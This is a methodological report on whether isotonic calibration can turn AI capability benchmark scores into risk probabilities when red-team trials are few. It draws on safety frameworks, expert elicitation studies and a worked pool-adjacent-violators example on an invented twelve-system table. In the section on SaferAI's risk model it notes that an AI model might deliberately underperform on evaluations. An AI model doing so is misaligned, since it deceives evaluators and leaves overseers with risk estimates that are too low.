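# Isotonic calibration of AI capability scores: can a rising curve from score to risk be trusted with few red-team trials?

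## Scores, red-team trials and the probability being estimated

Isotonic calibration is a statistical method for turning scores into probabilities. It uses past cases with both a score and a yes-or-no outcome to fit a curve that never falls as the score rises. The curve's height at a given score is the estimated probability of the outcome. Machine-learning practitioners use the method to correct classifiers whose stated confidence does not match how often they are right. In AI safety, the score could come from a test of dangerous skills and the outcome from an attempt to make the system carry out a dangerous task. Such attempts cost far more than tests, so there will be plenty of scores but only a handful of outcomes to fit the curve. Whether the resulting probabilities can be trusted depends on exactly what the scores and outcomes measure.

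A *capability evaluation* tests what an AI system can do. Here the term covers only tests whose results bear on possible serious harm. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body of AI developers, lists the usual subjects as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and some kinds of autonomous behaviour. The evaluation produces a *score*, such as the share of benchmark tasks the system solved.

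Red-teaming means playing the adversary to find weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that red-teaming results vary with the team's make-up and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model can use. Statistical analysis needs a narrower term, so a *red-team trial* here means one attempt to get a system to complete a dangerous task or a safe stand-in for it, such as breaking into an isolated copy of a company network. A stated protocol fixes the conditions above for each trial. A success counts as 1 and a failure as 0.

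*Elicitation effort* is everything an evaluator uses to draw out what a system can do: tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes), attempts, tools, prompting, and fine-tuning, which is further training for the task. The easiest part to measure is the *token budget*, the amount of text a system may read and write in one attempt. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better elicitation improved performance by as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. Evaluators do not always aim for the maximum, since they may want to know what an ordinary user gets out of a system. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine countries and the European Union, asks only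 for a level of elicitation relevant to what the evaluators want to measure. But evaluators do have to state the level they used. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, describes a capability claim without its elicitation conditions as a claim about a testing configuration.

### Why anyone would want a probability

A score of 63 has no meaning outside its benchmark, but developers and regulators must make decisions about risk. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*). According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires providers to estimate both for every systemic risk they identify.

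A probability can also be used in a decision rule. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, give the standard rule, which is to act when the probability exceeds the loss from a false alarm divided by the combined loss from a false alarm and a miss. Suppose that needless safeguards on a harmless system cause a loss of 1 unit, and that releasing a dangerous system without them causes a loss of 19. The developer should then add the safeguards when the probability of danger exceeds 1/20, or 5 percent. The developer can't compare a benchmark score of 63 with that threshold.

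Benchmark scores are also faster to obtain than results from human trials. *Uplift* is how much having an AI system increases a person's chance of completing a task, and measuring it takes experiments with human participants. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that these studies can take months, while frontier models advance from week to week. It proposes predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores and using human trials for spot checks and when the forecast crosses a threshold.

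### Twelve invented systems

The following invented data set is small enough to work through by hand and about as large as a real one might be. Each of twelve AI systems has one benchmark score, which evaluators obtained at either a low (L) or a high (H) token budget. Each system then went through one red-team trial under the same protocol.

| System | Benchmark score | Token budget behind the score | Trial outcome |
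|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | L | 0 |
| 2 | 18 | L | 0 |
| 3 | 25 | H | 0 |
| 4 | 31 | L | 1 |
| 5 | 38 | H | 0 |
| 6 | 44 | H | 0 |
| 7 | 52 | L | 1 |
| 8 | 57 | H | 0 |
| 9 | 63 | L | 1 |
| 10 | 70 | H | 1 |
| 11 | 78 | H | 0 |
| 12 | 85 | H | 1 |

Five of the twelve trials succeeded. Successes are more common among the high scores towards the bottom of the table, but system 4 succeeded with a score of 31 and system 11 failed with 78.

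### Calibration and ranking

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 30 percent chance, about 30 percent of them occur. This can only be checked over a group of forecasts. The idea comes from meteorology, and Silva Filho and colleagues illustrate it with 123 rain forecasts from 1920. Fifteen of them gave a chance of rain between 40 and 49 percent. It rained on eight of those occasions, or 53 percent, so the forecaster's probabilities in that band were a little too low.

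A benchmark score is not a probability to begin with, so it needs a *calibration map*, a function *c* that assigns a probability *c(s)* to each score *s*. With *S* for the score of a randomly chosen case and *Y* for its outcome, the map is calibrated if

P(*Y* = 1 | *c(S)* = *p*) = *p*

for every probability *p* that it gives out. Isotonic regression is one way of choosing *c*.

Ranking is a different property, usually measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (2012) defines AUC as the probability that a randomly drawn positive case has a higher score than a randomly drawn negative one. In the invented data, the five successes and seven failures form 35 pairs. The successful system has the higher score in 27 of them, so the AUC is 27/35, or 0.77. Chance would give 0.5, and a perfect ordering would give 1.

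That figure would stay the same if the scores were relabelled in any way that kept their order. If each score is read as a percentage chance of success, the twelve systems together should produce 5.7 successes on average. Squaring the percentages, so that 70 percent becomes 49 and 10 percent becomes 1, lowers the expected number to 3.4. The ordering gives no reason to prefer either reading. Only trial results could show which is better, and five successes in twelve trials are hardly enough to do so.

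Neither good ranking nor good calibration guarantees the other. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, describe a model that gives every negative case a probability just below 0.5 and every positive case one just above. It ranks the cases perfectly, but its probabilities are badly wrong. Conversely, a model that always returns the overall rate of the outcome is perfectly calibrated but cannot rank cases at all. Such a model would assign 42 percent to each of the twelve systems, whatever its score.

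In medicine, the difference between ranking patients well and estimating their risk accurately can change how many are treated. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models of the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, which an earlier study had tested on two million British patients. The models ranked patients about equally well, with AUCs of 0.771 and 0.776. But at the usual treatment threshold of 20 percent, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while NICE Framingham would select 206, nearly twice as many, because it overestimated the risk.

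The case for isotonic calibration rests on a separation described in *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss*, which divides the search for accurate probabilities into finding a good ranking and then finding the transformation that turns it into probabilities. Benchmarks would supply the ranking, and red-team trials would be used to fit the transformation. The trials therefore cannot correct a poor ranking, because a curve that never falls can give two systems the same probability but cannot reverse their order. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) states that no order-preserving calibrator, including isotonic regression, can add discriminating power that the scores lack.

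### Three meanings of "risk probability"

The 0s and 1s in the table record trial results. People who ask for the risk of a system usually have something else in mind, and at least three different events can hide behind the phrase:

- *Trial success*: the next trial under the same protocol succeeds.
- *Capability*: the system can do the task, in the sense that some realistic effort would bring it out.
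- *Harm*: somebody uses the system, or the system acts, and damage follows in the world.

System 6 failed its only trial. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that its probability of trial success under the protocol is 2 percent. If a criminal group can make 200 independent attempts and can tell when one has worked, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 percent. For an adversary with those means, the system has the capability. The probability of harm also depends on whether such a group obtains the system and tries, say a 1 in 100 chance in a given year, and on whether what worked in the test also works against a defended target, say a 1 in 10 chance. The probability of harm in that year is then 0.01 × 0.98 × 0.1, or about 0.1 percent. With a hundred such groups acting independently, it would be about 9 percent for the same system.

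The same system can therefore have a "risk" of 2 percent, 98 percent or 0.1 percent, depending on which probability is meant. A curve fitted to the table estimates only the probability of trial success, and estimating either of the other two probabilities requires a further argument.

For capability, that argument requires specifying whose effort counts as realistic. The Frontier Model Forum proposes matching elicitation to what relevant adversaries could achieve with their resources. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades the safety policies of AI companies, quotes one policy with the same principle and notes that the policy could be more specific about those resources. Until evaluators specify them, "has the capability" is not a yes-or-no outcome. Once the effort is fixed, the system either can do the task or cannot, so a probability of capability expresses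 the evaluator's ignorance, whereas trial success has a frequency that more trials would reveal. Safeguards can also make trial success differ from capability, because a model may have hazardous knowledge and still refuse to share it. For that reason, *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, reports knowledge, resistance to misuse and severity of harmful answers as three separate measures and does not add them up.

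Harm depends on facts that testing the system cannot reveal. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) sketches expected harm as a product of three factors: how often the model fails on the benchmark, how common the situation is in real use, and how severe the consequences are. A red-team trial can inform the first factor at most. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise treats the likelihood of harm as separate from capability, because estimating it also requires knowing how a system tends to use its abilities. A trial can also overstate the risk. Organisers give participants a clear goal, a laboratory and materials, which the Frontier Model Forum observes removes obstacles a real attacker would face.

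### Trials, scenarios and models

Evaluators must also choose the unit over which they count a frequency. They can count over repeated *trials* of one system on one task, over *scenarios* (different tasks or attack settings), or over *models*. These three counts can differ greatly within one study. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) draws on two sets of cybersecurity results. The first covers 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the solver breaks through security defences to find a hidden piece of text. Ten models attempted each task five times, for a total of 3,550 runs. The second covers a single scenario, a simulated attack in 32 steps, which five models attempted five times each, for a total of 25 runs. Every model in both sets came from Anthropic or OpenAI.

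A large sample of one unit, such as tries, does not make up for a small sample of another, such as questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates variation between tries at the same question from variation between questions. The models it examined averaged roughly 83 percent on two sets of reasoning problems, one about small data tables and one about logical fallacies. Their results on the table problems varied less between tries at the same question, but more between questions, than their results on the fallacy problems. Extra tries at the same questions would reveal little about how the models would do on new table questions.

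The number of models matters most when estimating a curve from score to risk. At a given level of effort, each model has one score and so occupies one point on the horizontal axis. A thousand more trials on system 6, which scored 44, would estimate the frequency for that system precisely, but would reveal nothing about another system with the same score and very little about the shape of the curve at other scores.

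Distinct models are scarce for reasons evaluators cannot change. Bengio and colleagues report that a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and that a small number of models underlie applications across many sectors. They also cite evidence that separately developed models come to process information in similar ways. Successive releases from one company have even more in common, so twelve listed models may provide fewer than twelve independent cases. The invented data set is more favorable than reality in this respect, since its twelve systems stand for twelve separate models, but it still covers only one protocol.

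### Four requirements

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulators should make developers state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, such as whether a stand-in task is valid and whether elicitation was adequate. They think that many of these assumptions cannot currently be justified well. Reading a probability for a new system off an isotonic curve takes four:

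1. *A defined outcome.* The evaluator states beforehand which event the probability refers to, under which protocol and with how much effort. If the claim is about capability or harm, a separate argument has to lead there from trial success.
2. *Monotonicity.* The true probability of the outcome never falls as the score rises. The failure of system 11 at 78, after a success at 70, does not refute this, since a single trial can fail by luck. Unequal token budgets are a more serious threat, because a low score may reflect a small budget and not a weak system.
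3. *Transport.* A map fitted on some systems and conditions holds for the next one. Silva Filho and colleagues largely confine their survey to classifiers at work in the setting where somebody calibrated them, whereas a new AI model is by definition outside the old sample.
4. *Enough independent trials.* The outcomes are numerous enough, and separate enough from one another, to fix the height of the curve to within a margin that would matter for the decision.

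## How evaluators now turn scores into risk estimates

Most AI developers and evaluators use one or two score thresholds to draw conclusions about risk, and a few have asked experts to attach a probability to each level of performance. In nearly every case, they rely on expert judgement to link scores to risk, where isotonic calibration would use red-team outcomes.

### Thresholds as maps with two or three steps

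The leading developers publish safety frameworks, company policies that tie safeguards to capability thresholds. A single threshold amounts to a monotone calibration map with one step, because every score below the threshold gets one level of risk and every score above it gets a higher one. In the invented data set, a threshold of 60 would put eight systems below the line, two of which succeeded in their trials, and four above it, three of which succeeded. The estimated risk would then be 25 percent below the threshold and 75 percent above it. If trial success is the danger in question, the earlier decision rule, with its cut-off of 5 percent, would require safeguards for all twelve systems. A developer who knew only the threshold would have applied safeguards to only the four systems above it and released the other eight without any.

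Real frameworks don't assign a level of risk to each capability threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded twelve of them, and every developer scored below 25 percent on defining a risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm it would accept. Thresholds often depend on words such as "severe", with no measurable condition.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1 concerns the synthesis of known weapons, and CB-2 the synthesis of novel ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document released with the model in September, places it past CB-1 but below CB-2. This judgement rested partly on comparing its scores with those of Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had already placed below CB-2. Across the whole set of evaluations, the two models differed only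 modestly, and Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had counted against Mythos 5.1. The comparison assumes monotonicity but doesn't require a fitted curve, since it infers only that a model scoring about the same as one below the threshold is probably below it too.

In November 2026 Anthropic again reached a verdict of below CB-2, this time for Claude Mythos 5.2, although the results had improved. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the model's system card, quotes an exercise in which participants worked with the model on two scientific scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. But no report scored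 more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model repeatedly overestimated how new its ideas were. Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict, but he complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows what higher number would have changed it, and he doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance.

Anthropic comes closer to a numerical rule on the automation of AI research. The Opus 5.5 card reports that internal measures do not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. A numerical threshold makes it clearer where the risk judgment changes, but measurement error can then determine which side a model falls on. According to Mowshowitz, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that research inside Anthropic had accelerated by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the relevant threshold. Outside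 testing does not necessarily settle such questions. METR (2026) had ten working days of access to Opus 5.5, tested it on five tasks, and stated that it did not aim to verify compliance with any specific Anthropic threshold.

The thresholds can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and automated AI research among the changes to company policy. A calibration curve that used past verdicts as outcomes would therefore mix judgments made against different thresholds. A capability score also cannot distinguish between two products built on the same model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

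There is a reasonable case for setting thresholds without estimating risk numerically. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) recommend that experts agree on the dangerous level of a capability while they design the evaluation, to avoid arguing about it after the results are in. The level could be a test score, a number of vulnerabilities found from a given list, or a described standard such as high-school performance. They prefer capability thresholds to risk thresholds because they want this early agreement. They still want a justification for why reaching the level makes the threat more likely, so their approach links capability to risk, but without a number.

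### A level read off a curve

Gekker and colleagues worked at Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular. The company's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes a way to reduce many test results to one level. Evaluators start with tests sorted by difficulty, run each test several times and plot the success rate at each difficulty. The resulting curve usually falls from nearly 100 percent to nearly zero. The capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses a preset rate, such as 10 percent.

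Suppose a model succeeds in 100, 90, 50, 20 and 0 percent of attempts at difficulties 1 to 5. If the preset rate is 10 percent, the model's level is 4.5, where a curve drawn with straight lines between the points crosses that rate. A preset rate of 50 percent would give a level of 3. The choice of rate should depend on the attacker, since someone who can try repeatedly may be content with one success in ten. A low rate also takes more attempts to measure. With ten attempts at each difficulty, a single success at difficulty 5 would raise the level from 4.5 to 5.

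Irregular leaves the link between the level and the probability of harm to threat modelling, the work of specifying who might attack whom and what they would need. A threat can have several routes, each with its own list of minimum capabilities, and a model poses the risk if it meets every minimum on any one list. For an autonomous attack on a large corporate network, skill at writing deceptive emails matters a great deal, but only once the model also has a basic ability to exploit weaknesses and move from machine to machine. Under this scheme the risk never falls when one capability improves and the others stay the same. But a single overall score can rank a model that completes a route below one that completes no route but scores higher on some capabilities.

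### Asking experts to draw the curve

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has tried to supply the missing probabilities by asking experts. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) report a pilot with Cybench, a benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag tasks. In their scenario, a criminal group breaks into an S&P 500 company through targeted deceptive emails, installs malware, takes control of the network and steals data or money. They studied only the malware step, assuming that the emails had worked and that the group had full access to the language model.

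Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each task. The researchers chose five tasks that resembled an attacker's work, with solve times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each task, they asked experts to suppose that it was the hardest one a language model could solve, and to estimate the probability that the group would succeed in creating malware with that model's help. They told the experts that the probability without a model was 25 percent, an estimate from professional forecasters in another study.

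Of twenty invited experts, eleven accepted, nine attended and seven finished. They worked in two groups and had 15 minutes for each task: seven and a half to read and give a first estimate, five to discuss it, and two and a half to revise it. The researchers later removed the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the question, so the averages below come from the final estimates of the other five.

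| Hardest task solved | Fastest human team | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 min | 28.0% | 25.5% | 27.0% |
| Network Tools | 42 min | 41.7% | 27.5% | 36.0% |
| Unbreakable | 123 min | 39.0% | 30.0% | 35.4% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 min | 58.3% | 33.0% | 48.2% |
| Frog WAF | 330 min | 71.7% | 38.0% | 58.2% |

Murray and colleagues used Bayesian interpolation to get a continuous curve, with less weight on points where the experts disagreed more. They present the curve as an illustration of the trend. Their headline estimates are a 30 to 35 percent chance of success with the models of that time and 40 to 65 percent with a model that solves practically all of Cybench.

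At the upper end of the range, the average is a compromise that none of the five people held. For the hardest task, their final estimates were 70, 70, 75, 38 and 38 percent, with none between 40 and 65. Group A, which gave the higher estimates, reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that can solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B thought that isolated puzzles show little about real malware development, where many problems are intertwined, and that few criminals know how to use a language model well. Asking more people would narrow the statistical margin around the average but would not settle this disagreement, which is about whether the benchmark measures the right thing. The five opinions are also not independent, since the two people in Group B gave identical final figures for each of the three hardest tasks.

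The average estimates also dip slightly from Network Tools to Unbreakable, although Unbreakable took the fastest humans three times as long. Two of the five experts lowered their estimates there. One found Unbreakable more tedious than creative, and the other saw little direct use for the trick it requires. An isotonic fit would level the two averages at 35.7 percent, which assumes the dip is noise, but the experts gave reasons for it. The procedure may also have contributed to the general rise, since everyone saw the tasks in order of difficulty and some participants reported feeling a pull to raise their estimates each time.

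Elicitation effort affects a model's score and therefore its risk estimate. In the original Cybench study, without guidance, no model solved a task that had taken humans more than 11 minutes. In a later government test with custom software around the models, every model reliably solved at least 11 of the 14 tasks with solve times of up to 32 minutes. Both tests included GPT-4o and o1-preview. Linear interpolation between the first two averages in the table gives a probability of about 28 percent for a limit of 11 minutes and 33 percent for a limit of 32. Better elicitation would thus account for most of the uplift that the pilot attributed to the models available at the time. The wording of the question was similarly ambiguous, as the experts were unsure whether "can solve" meant once or consistently, and in one attempt or several.

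The mapping from score to risk also has an upper limit. Only four Cybench tasks took humans longer than Frog WAF, and once a model solves every task, each more capable successor gets the same estimate of 40 to 65 percent. The experts made this mapping when leading models could reliably complete tasks of about half an hour. Every advance since then has moved scores towards the top of the range, where the experts disagreed most.

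### From one step to a year's damage

In December 2025 SaferAI published *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, which describes a way to extend the pilot to whole attacks. In it, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue that capability thresholds measure a source of risk rather than the risk itself. Their model for a numerical limit is aviation, where the US regulator requires failures that would prevent continued safe flight to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

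The method has six steps. Modellers choose scenarios, break each into factors, estimate the factors for attackers without AI, pick a benchmark to inform each factor, ask how the factor changes with benchmark performance, and combine the answers. In its simplest form the combination is a product:

expected annual damage = *N* × *A* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ × *D*

Here *N* is the number of attackers, *A* is the number of attempts each makes in a year, *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are the chances of completing each step after completing the earlier ones, and *D* is the damage from a successful attack. If a language model raises one of the chances from 25 to 35 percent and nothing else changes, expected damage grows by a factor of 1.4. Errors multiply in the same way, so if the estimates for five steps are each 20 percent too high, the result is about 2.5 times too high. To carry the uncertainty through to the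 result, the modellers fit a distribution to each expert's estimate and draw random values from it many times.

Murray and colleagues regard red-teaming and uplift studies as the most comprehensive evidence, but chose benchmarks as inputs because they cost less and stay useful longer. They also require that a benchmark's tasks can be ordered by difficulty, and assume that a model that solves a hard task will solve all the easier ones. They ask experts to imagine a model that solves the named task more than nine times in ten and mostly fails at anything harder. This resolves the pilot's ambiguity about what "can solve" means, though few real models' success rates drop so sharply as tasks get harder.

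Human experts need up to a month of part-time work for a single scenario, so the researchers also had a language model make the estimates. The language model first analyses the benchmark task and what a model that can solve the task could do. It then gives a probability as each of five invented cybersecurity experts, such as the leader of a team that simulates attacks, and the researchers average the five answers.

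They ran several checks on this estimator. It could estimate the difficulty of Cybench tasks from their descriptions. Its risk estimates rose with the difficulty of the tasks that the imagined attacker's model could solve, and they changed sensibly when attackers were stronger or defences were better. When they used two different cybersecurity benchmarks to inform the estimator, its uplift estimates for the same models differed by at most 3.6 percentage points.

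The rising estimates are evidence of the estimator's assumptions. A language model that has learned to associate more capable AI with more danger will produce a rising curve whether or not real attackers succeed more often. Red-team results could show that this association is wrong. The estimator's agreement with people is also weak support, because its trend and reasoning matched those of only one of two human groups. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that two methods can agree and both be wrong. To test the estimates against events, they propose registering predictions before uplift studies and looking for changes in records of real attacks. One of their models predicts a visible increase in a type of ransomware attack once AI systems saturate the BountyBench benchmark.

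The risk model's developers acknowledge that their current calculations assume the evaluation results are accurate. If evaluators fail to elicit what an AI model can do, or the AI model deliberately underperforms, every factor that relies on the benchmark will be too low at once. The developers expect that an explicit estimate of this possibility would outweigh any other parameter in the risk model.

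### From laboratory skill to epidemics

The best-known conversion for biological risk starts from an AI system's effect on what people can do, rather than from its score. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, considers a system that raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who could synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and that enables them to design worrying plans of attack. The report combines historical cases, expert judgement and base rates from comparable events, and concludes that the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, or from about once in 670 years to once in a century.

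GovAI estimates the increase at 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing that by the added probability of 0.85 percentage points gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. At that severity, even a small change in probability, or an error of the same size in estimating it, has a large effect on expected deaths.

Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the report. Their median estimates were similar to the report's, though all of them were highly uncertain. Their agreement is weaker evidence than eleven separate calculations would have been, because they were reviewing an existing estimate. For calibration, the larger problem is that the conversion starts from 10 percentage points of uplift, which no benchmark score gives directly. The conversion also covers only two situations, with and without the added capability, so it does not show what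 5 or 20 points would do.

### Ask about the steps or about the outcome?

Some critics of SaferAI's approach would skip the chain of factors, show experts everything known about a new model, and ask them directly for the likely annual damage. A product of fixed factors leaves out effects that could dominate the total: profitable attacks attract more attackers, heavy losses push companies to improve their defences, and the easiest targets run out. Experts who estimate the total directly can take these effects into account. The critics also distrust agreement on narrow questions. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine, and the modeller's choice of structure hides that disagreement.

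The modellers reply that narrow questions are easier to answer. Given a broad question, each expert may imagine a different scenario, so disagreement about the total could reflect different readings of the question. Estimating the factors separately also shows which step contributes most to the risk, and so where a defence would help. The modellers concede that treating the factors as independent is a limitation, that combining them may cancel the benefit of asking narrow questions, and that they have not yet compared the two approaches.

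The critics have the stronger case for now on the accuracy of the total. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a question can leave out routes that an expert would have considered implicitly, and that estimates based on different imagined mechanisms may not form a coherent scenario. The modellers have a stronger case when somebody has to inspect the estimate, because a reader can dispute a stated probability for one step more easily than a single overall figure. But the pilot asked about only one step, and its experts still split into two camps. Neither way of asking provides the outcomes needed to fit a calibration curve.

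### The nearest published isotonic fit

No published work appears to fit an isotonic curve from capability scores to red-team outcomes. Researchers use isotonic calibration elsewhere in AI evaluation, for instance to correct the scores AI judges give to other models' answers. The closest case to capability testing is a reanalysis of METR's data on time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes, that it completes with a given probability, usually 50 percent. This makes it a capability level in Irregular's sense, with difficulty measured in human time.

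METR fits a logistic curve, which is a symmetrical S shape, to each model's results. In *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, Gulyas (2026) replaced it with an isotonic curve, which can take any shape as long as the chance of success never rises with task length. Gulyas compared the two on 18 models released between March 2023 and December 2025, fitting each curve to part of the data and testing it on the rest. Each curve was judged by its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, where lower is better. The isotonic curves scored 0.1115, 8 percent lower than the logistic curves' 0.1212.

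An isotonic curve is flexible, but it consists of flat stretches and jumps, so small changes in the data can abruptly shift the point where it crosses 50 percent. Gulyas steadied this point by refitting the curve to many random resamples and using the median. Even then, the isotonic 50 percent horizons followed a smooth trend over time less closely than the logistic ones did, with an R² (the share of variation that the trend explains) of 0.852 against 0.916.

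His result supports using isotonic regression for a different relationship from the one in the twelve-system table. He assumes only that a given model does worse on longer tasks, and he fits each model's curve to that model's own attempts at a whole set of tasks, whereas the table has one trial per system.

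## How pool-adjacent-violators fits a rising curve

The procedure that Gulyas used for time horizons also works on the twelve-system table, with benchmark scores in place of task lengths.

Number the systems in order of score, and write *y*ᵢ for the outcome of system *i*. Isotonic regression chooses the fitted values *m*₁ to *m*ₙ that make the sum

*w*₁(*y*₁ − *m*₁)² + *w*₂(*y*₂ − *m*₂)² + … + *w*ₙ(*y*ₙ − *m*ₙ)²

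as small as possible, subject to the condition *m*₁ ≤ *m*₂ ≤ … ≤ *m*ₙ. The weight *w*ᵢ sets how much system *i* counts. If evaluators run several trials on a system, *y*ᵢ is its success rate and *w*ᵢ the number of trials. In the table every weight is 1.

Without the order restriction, the best fit would copy the outcomes, giving every system a probability of 0 or 1. *Isotone Optimization in R* (de Leeuw, Hornik and Mair, 2009) points out that this restriction is all that prevents such a perfect fit. The analyst has no other settings to choose.

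### Pooling the twelve systems

Pool-adjacent-violators (PAV) solves this problem by averaging neighbours that are in the wrong order:

1. Sort the cases by score and treat each one as a block of its own, with its outcome as the block's value.
2. Find two neighbouring blocks where the left one has the higher value.
3. Merge them. The new block's value is the weighted average of the two old values, and its weight is the sum of the two old weights.
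4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no block has a higher value than the block to its right.

Systems 1 to 3 all failed, so they are already in order. The first violation comes at systems 4 and 5, a success followed by a failure. Working from left to right, PAV makes five merges:

| Merge | Left block | Right block | Value of merged block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System 4: 1 | System 5: 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | Systems 4–5: 1/2 | System 6: 0 | 1/3 |
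| 3 | System 7: 1 | System 8: 0 | 1/2 |
| 4 | System 10: 1 | System 11: 0 | 1/2 |
| 5 | System 9: 1 | Systems 10–11: 1/2 | 2/3 |

In the second merge, the shared value of systems 4 and 5 counts twice and the value of system 6 counts once, so the new value is (2 × 1/2 + 1 × 0)/3, or 1/3. The fifth merge goes back to system 9 because the fourth merge lowered system 10 to 1/2, below system 9. The two were in order at first because both had succeeded.

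The final fit is 0 for scores from 10 to 25, 1/3 from 31 to 44, 1/2 at 52 and 57, 2/3 from 63 to 78, and 1 at 85.

PAV gives more weight to systems with more trials. Suppose evaluators had run four trials on system 11 and all had failed. Merging it with system 10 would give 1/5, and adding system 9 would give 2/6, or 1/3. That is below the 1/2 of systems 7 and 8, so PAV would pool all five systems at 3/8.

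Two systems may also have the same score. De Leeuw and colleagues describe three ways of handling ties, one of which lets tied cases have different fitted values. A calibration map can't allow that, because it has to return one probability for each score. Wüthrich and Ziegel (2023), in *Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio*, replace tied outcomes with their weighted average before pooling. If system 5 had scored 31, like system 4, both would have started at 1/2, and the final fit would have been the same.

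### The same answer from a formula

The fitted values also have an explicit formula. Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026), in *An analysis of binary isotonic regression*, give it as

*m*ₖ = min over *j* ≥ *k* of [ max over *i* ≤ *k* of the average of *y*ᵢ, …, *y*ⱼ ]

The fitted value for system *k* depends on the averages of all unbroken runs of systems that include *k*. For each possible right-hand end *j*, the method uses the left-hand end *i* that gives the highest average. The fitted value is the lowest of these maxima.

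For system 11, which failed with a score of 78, the run can end at system 11 or 12. If it ends at 11, starting at systems 11, 10, 9, 8 and 7 gives averages of 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2 and 3/5. Earlier starts give at most 1/2, so the maximum is 2/3. If the run ends at 12, the maximum is 3/4, again with a start at system 9. The smaller of the two maximums is 2/3, which matches the result of pooling.

### Block averages

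Every fitted value is the raw success rate of its block. System 9 gets 2/3 because two of the three trials on systems 9 to 11 succeeded. The other nine trials affect that value only by determining where the block begins and ends. Because of this averaging, the twelve fitted values add up to 5, the total number of successes.

It also means that the fit is perfectly calibrated on the data that produced it. Among the three systems with a fitted value of 1/3, one third succeeded, and the success rate in every other block also equals its fitted value. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (Berta, Bach and Jordan, 2023) proves that the calibration error on the fitting data is always zero. An evaluator who checks the curve against the same twelve trials will therefore find perfect agreement even if the scores are random numbers, so the curve can only be tested on new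 trials.

With yes-or-no outcomes, a few trials can produce only a few different success rates. Rossellini and colleagues find the maximum number of distinct fitted values by counting the fractions with the smallest denominators first: 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, then 1/4 and 3/4. The first five values need at least ten trials, and 1/4 needs a block of at least four more, so twelve trials allow at most five distinct values and eighteen allow seven. The invented data reach the maximum of five.

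More noise usually means fewer blocks. In a simulated example with 100 continuous outcomes, Wüthrich and Ziegel got 46 blocks with low noise and 13 with noise ten times larger. They prove that the expected number of blocks falls as noise of this kind increases.

### Only the order of the scores matters

PAV uses the scores only to sort the systems. If system 12 had scored 99 instead of 85, or if every score were squared, the twelve fitted values would be the same. This suits benchmarks, where going from 20 to 30 may reflect a very different gain in skill than going from 70 to 80. But it discards information when the spacing between scores is meaningful. Two systems in a block get the same probability whether their scores differ by one point or by fifty.

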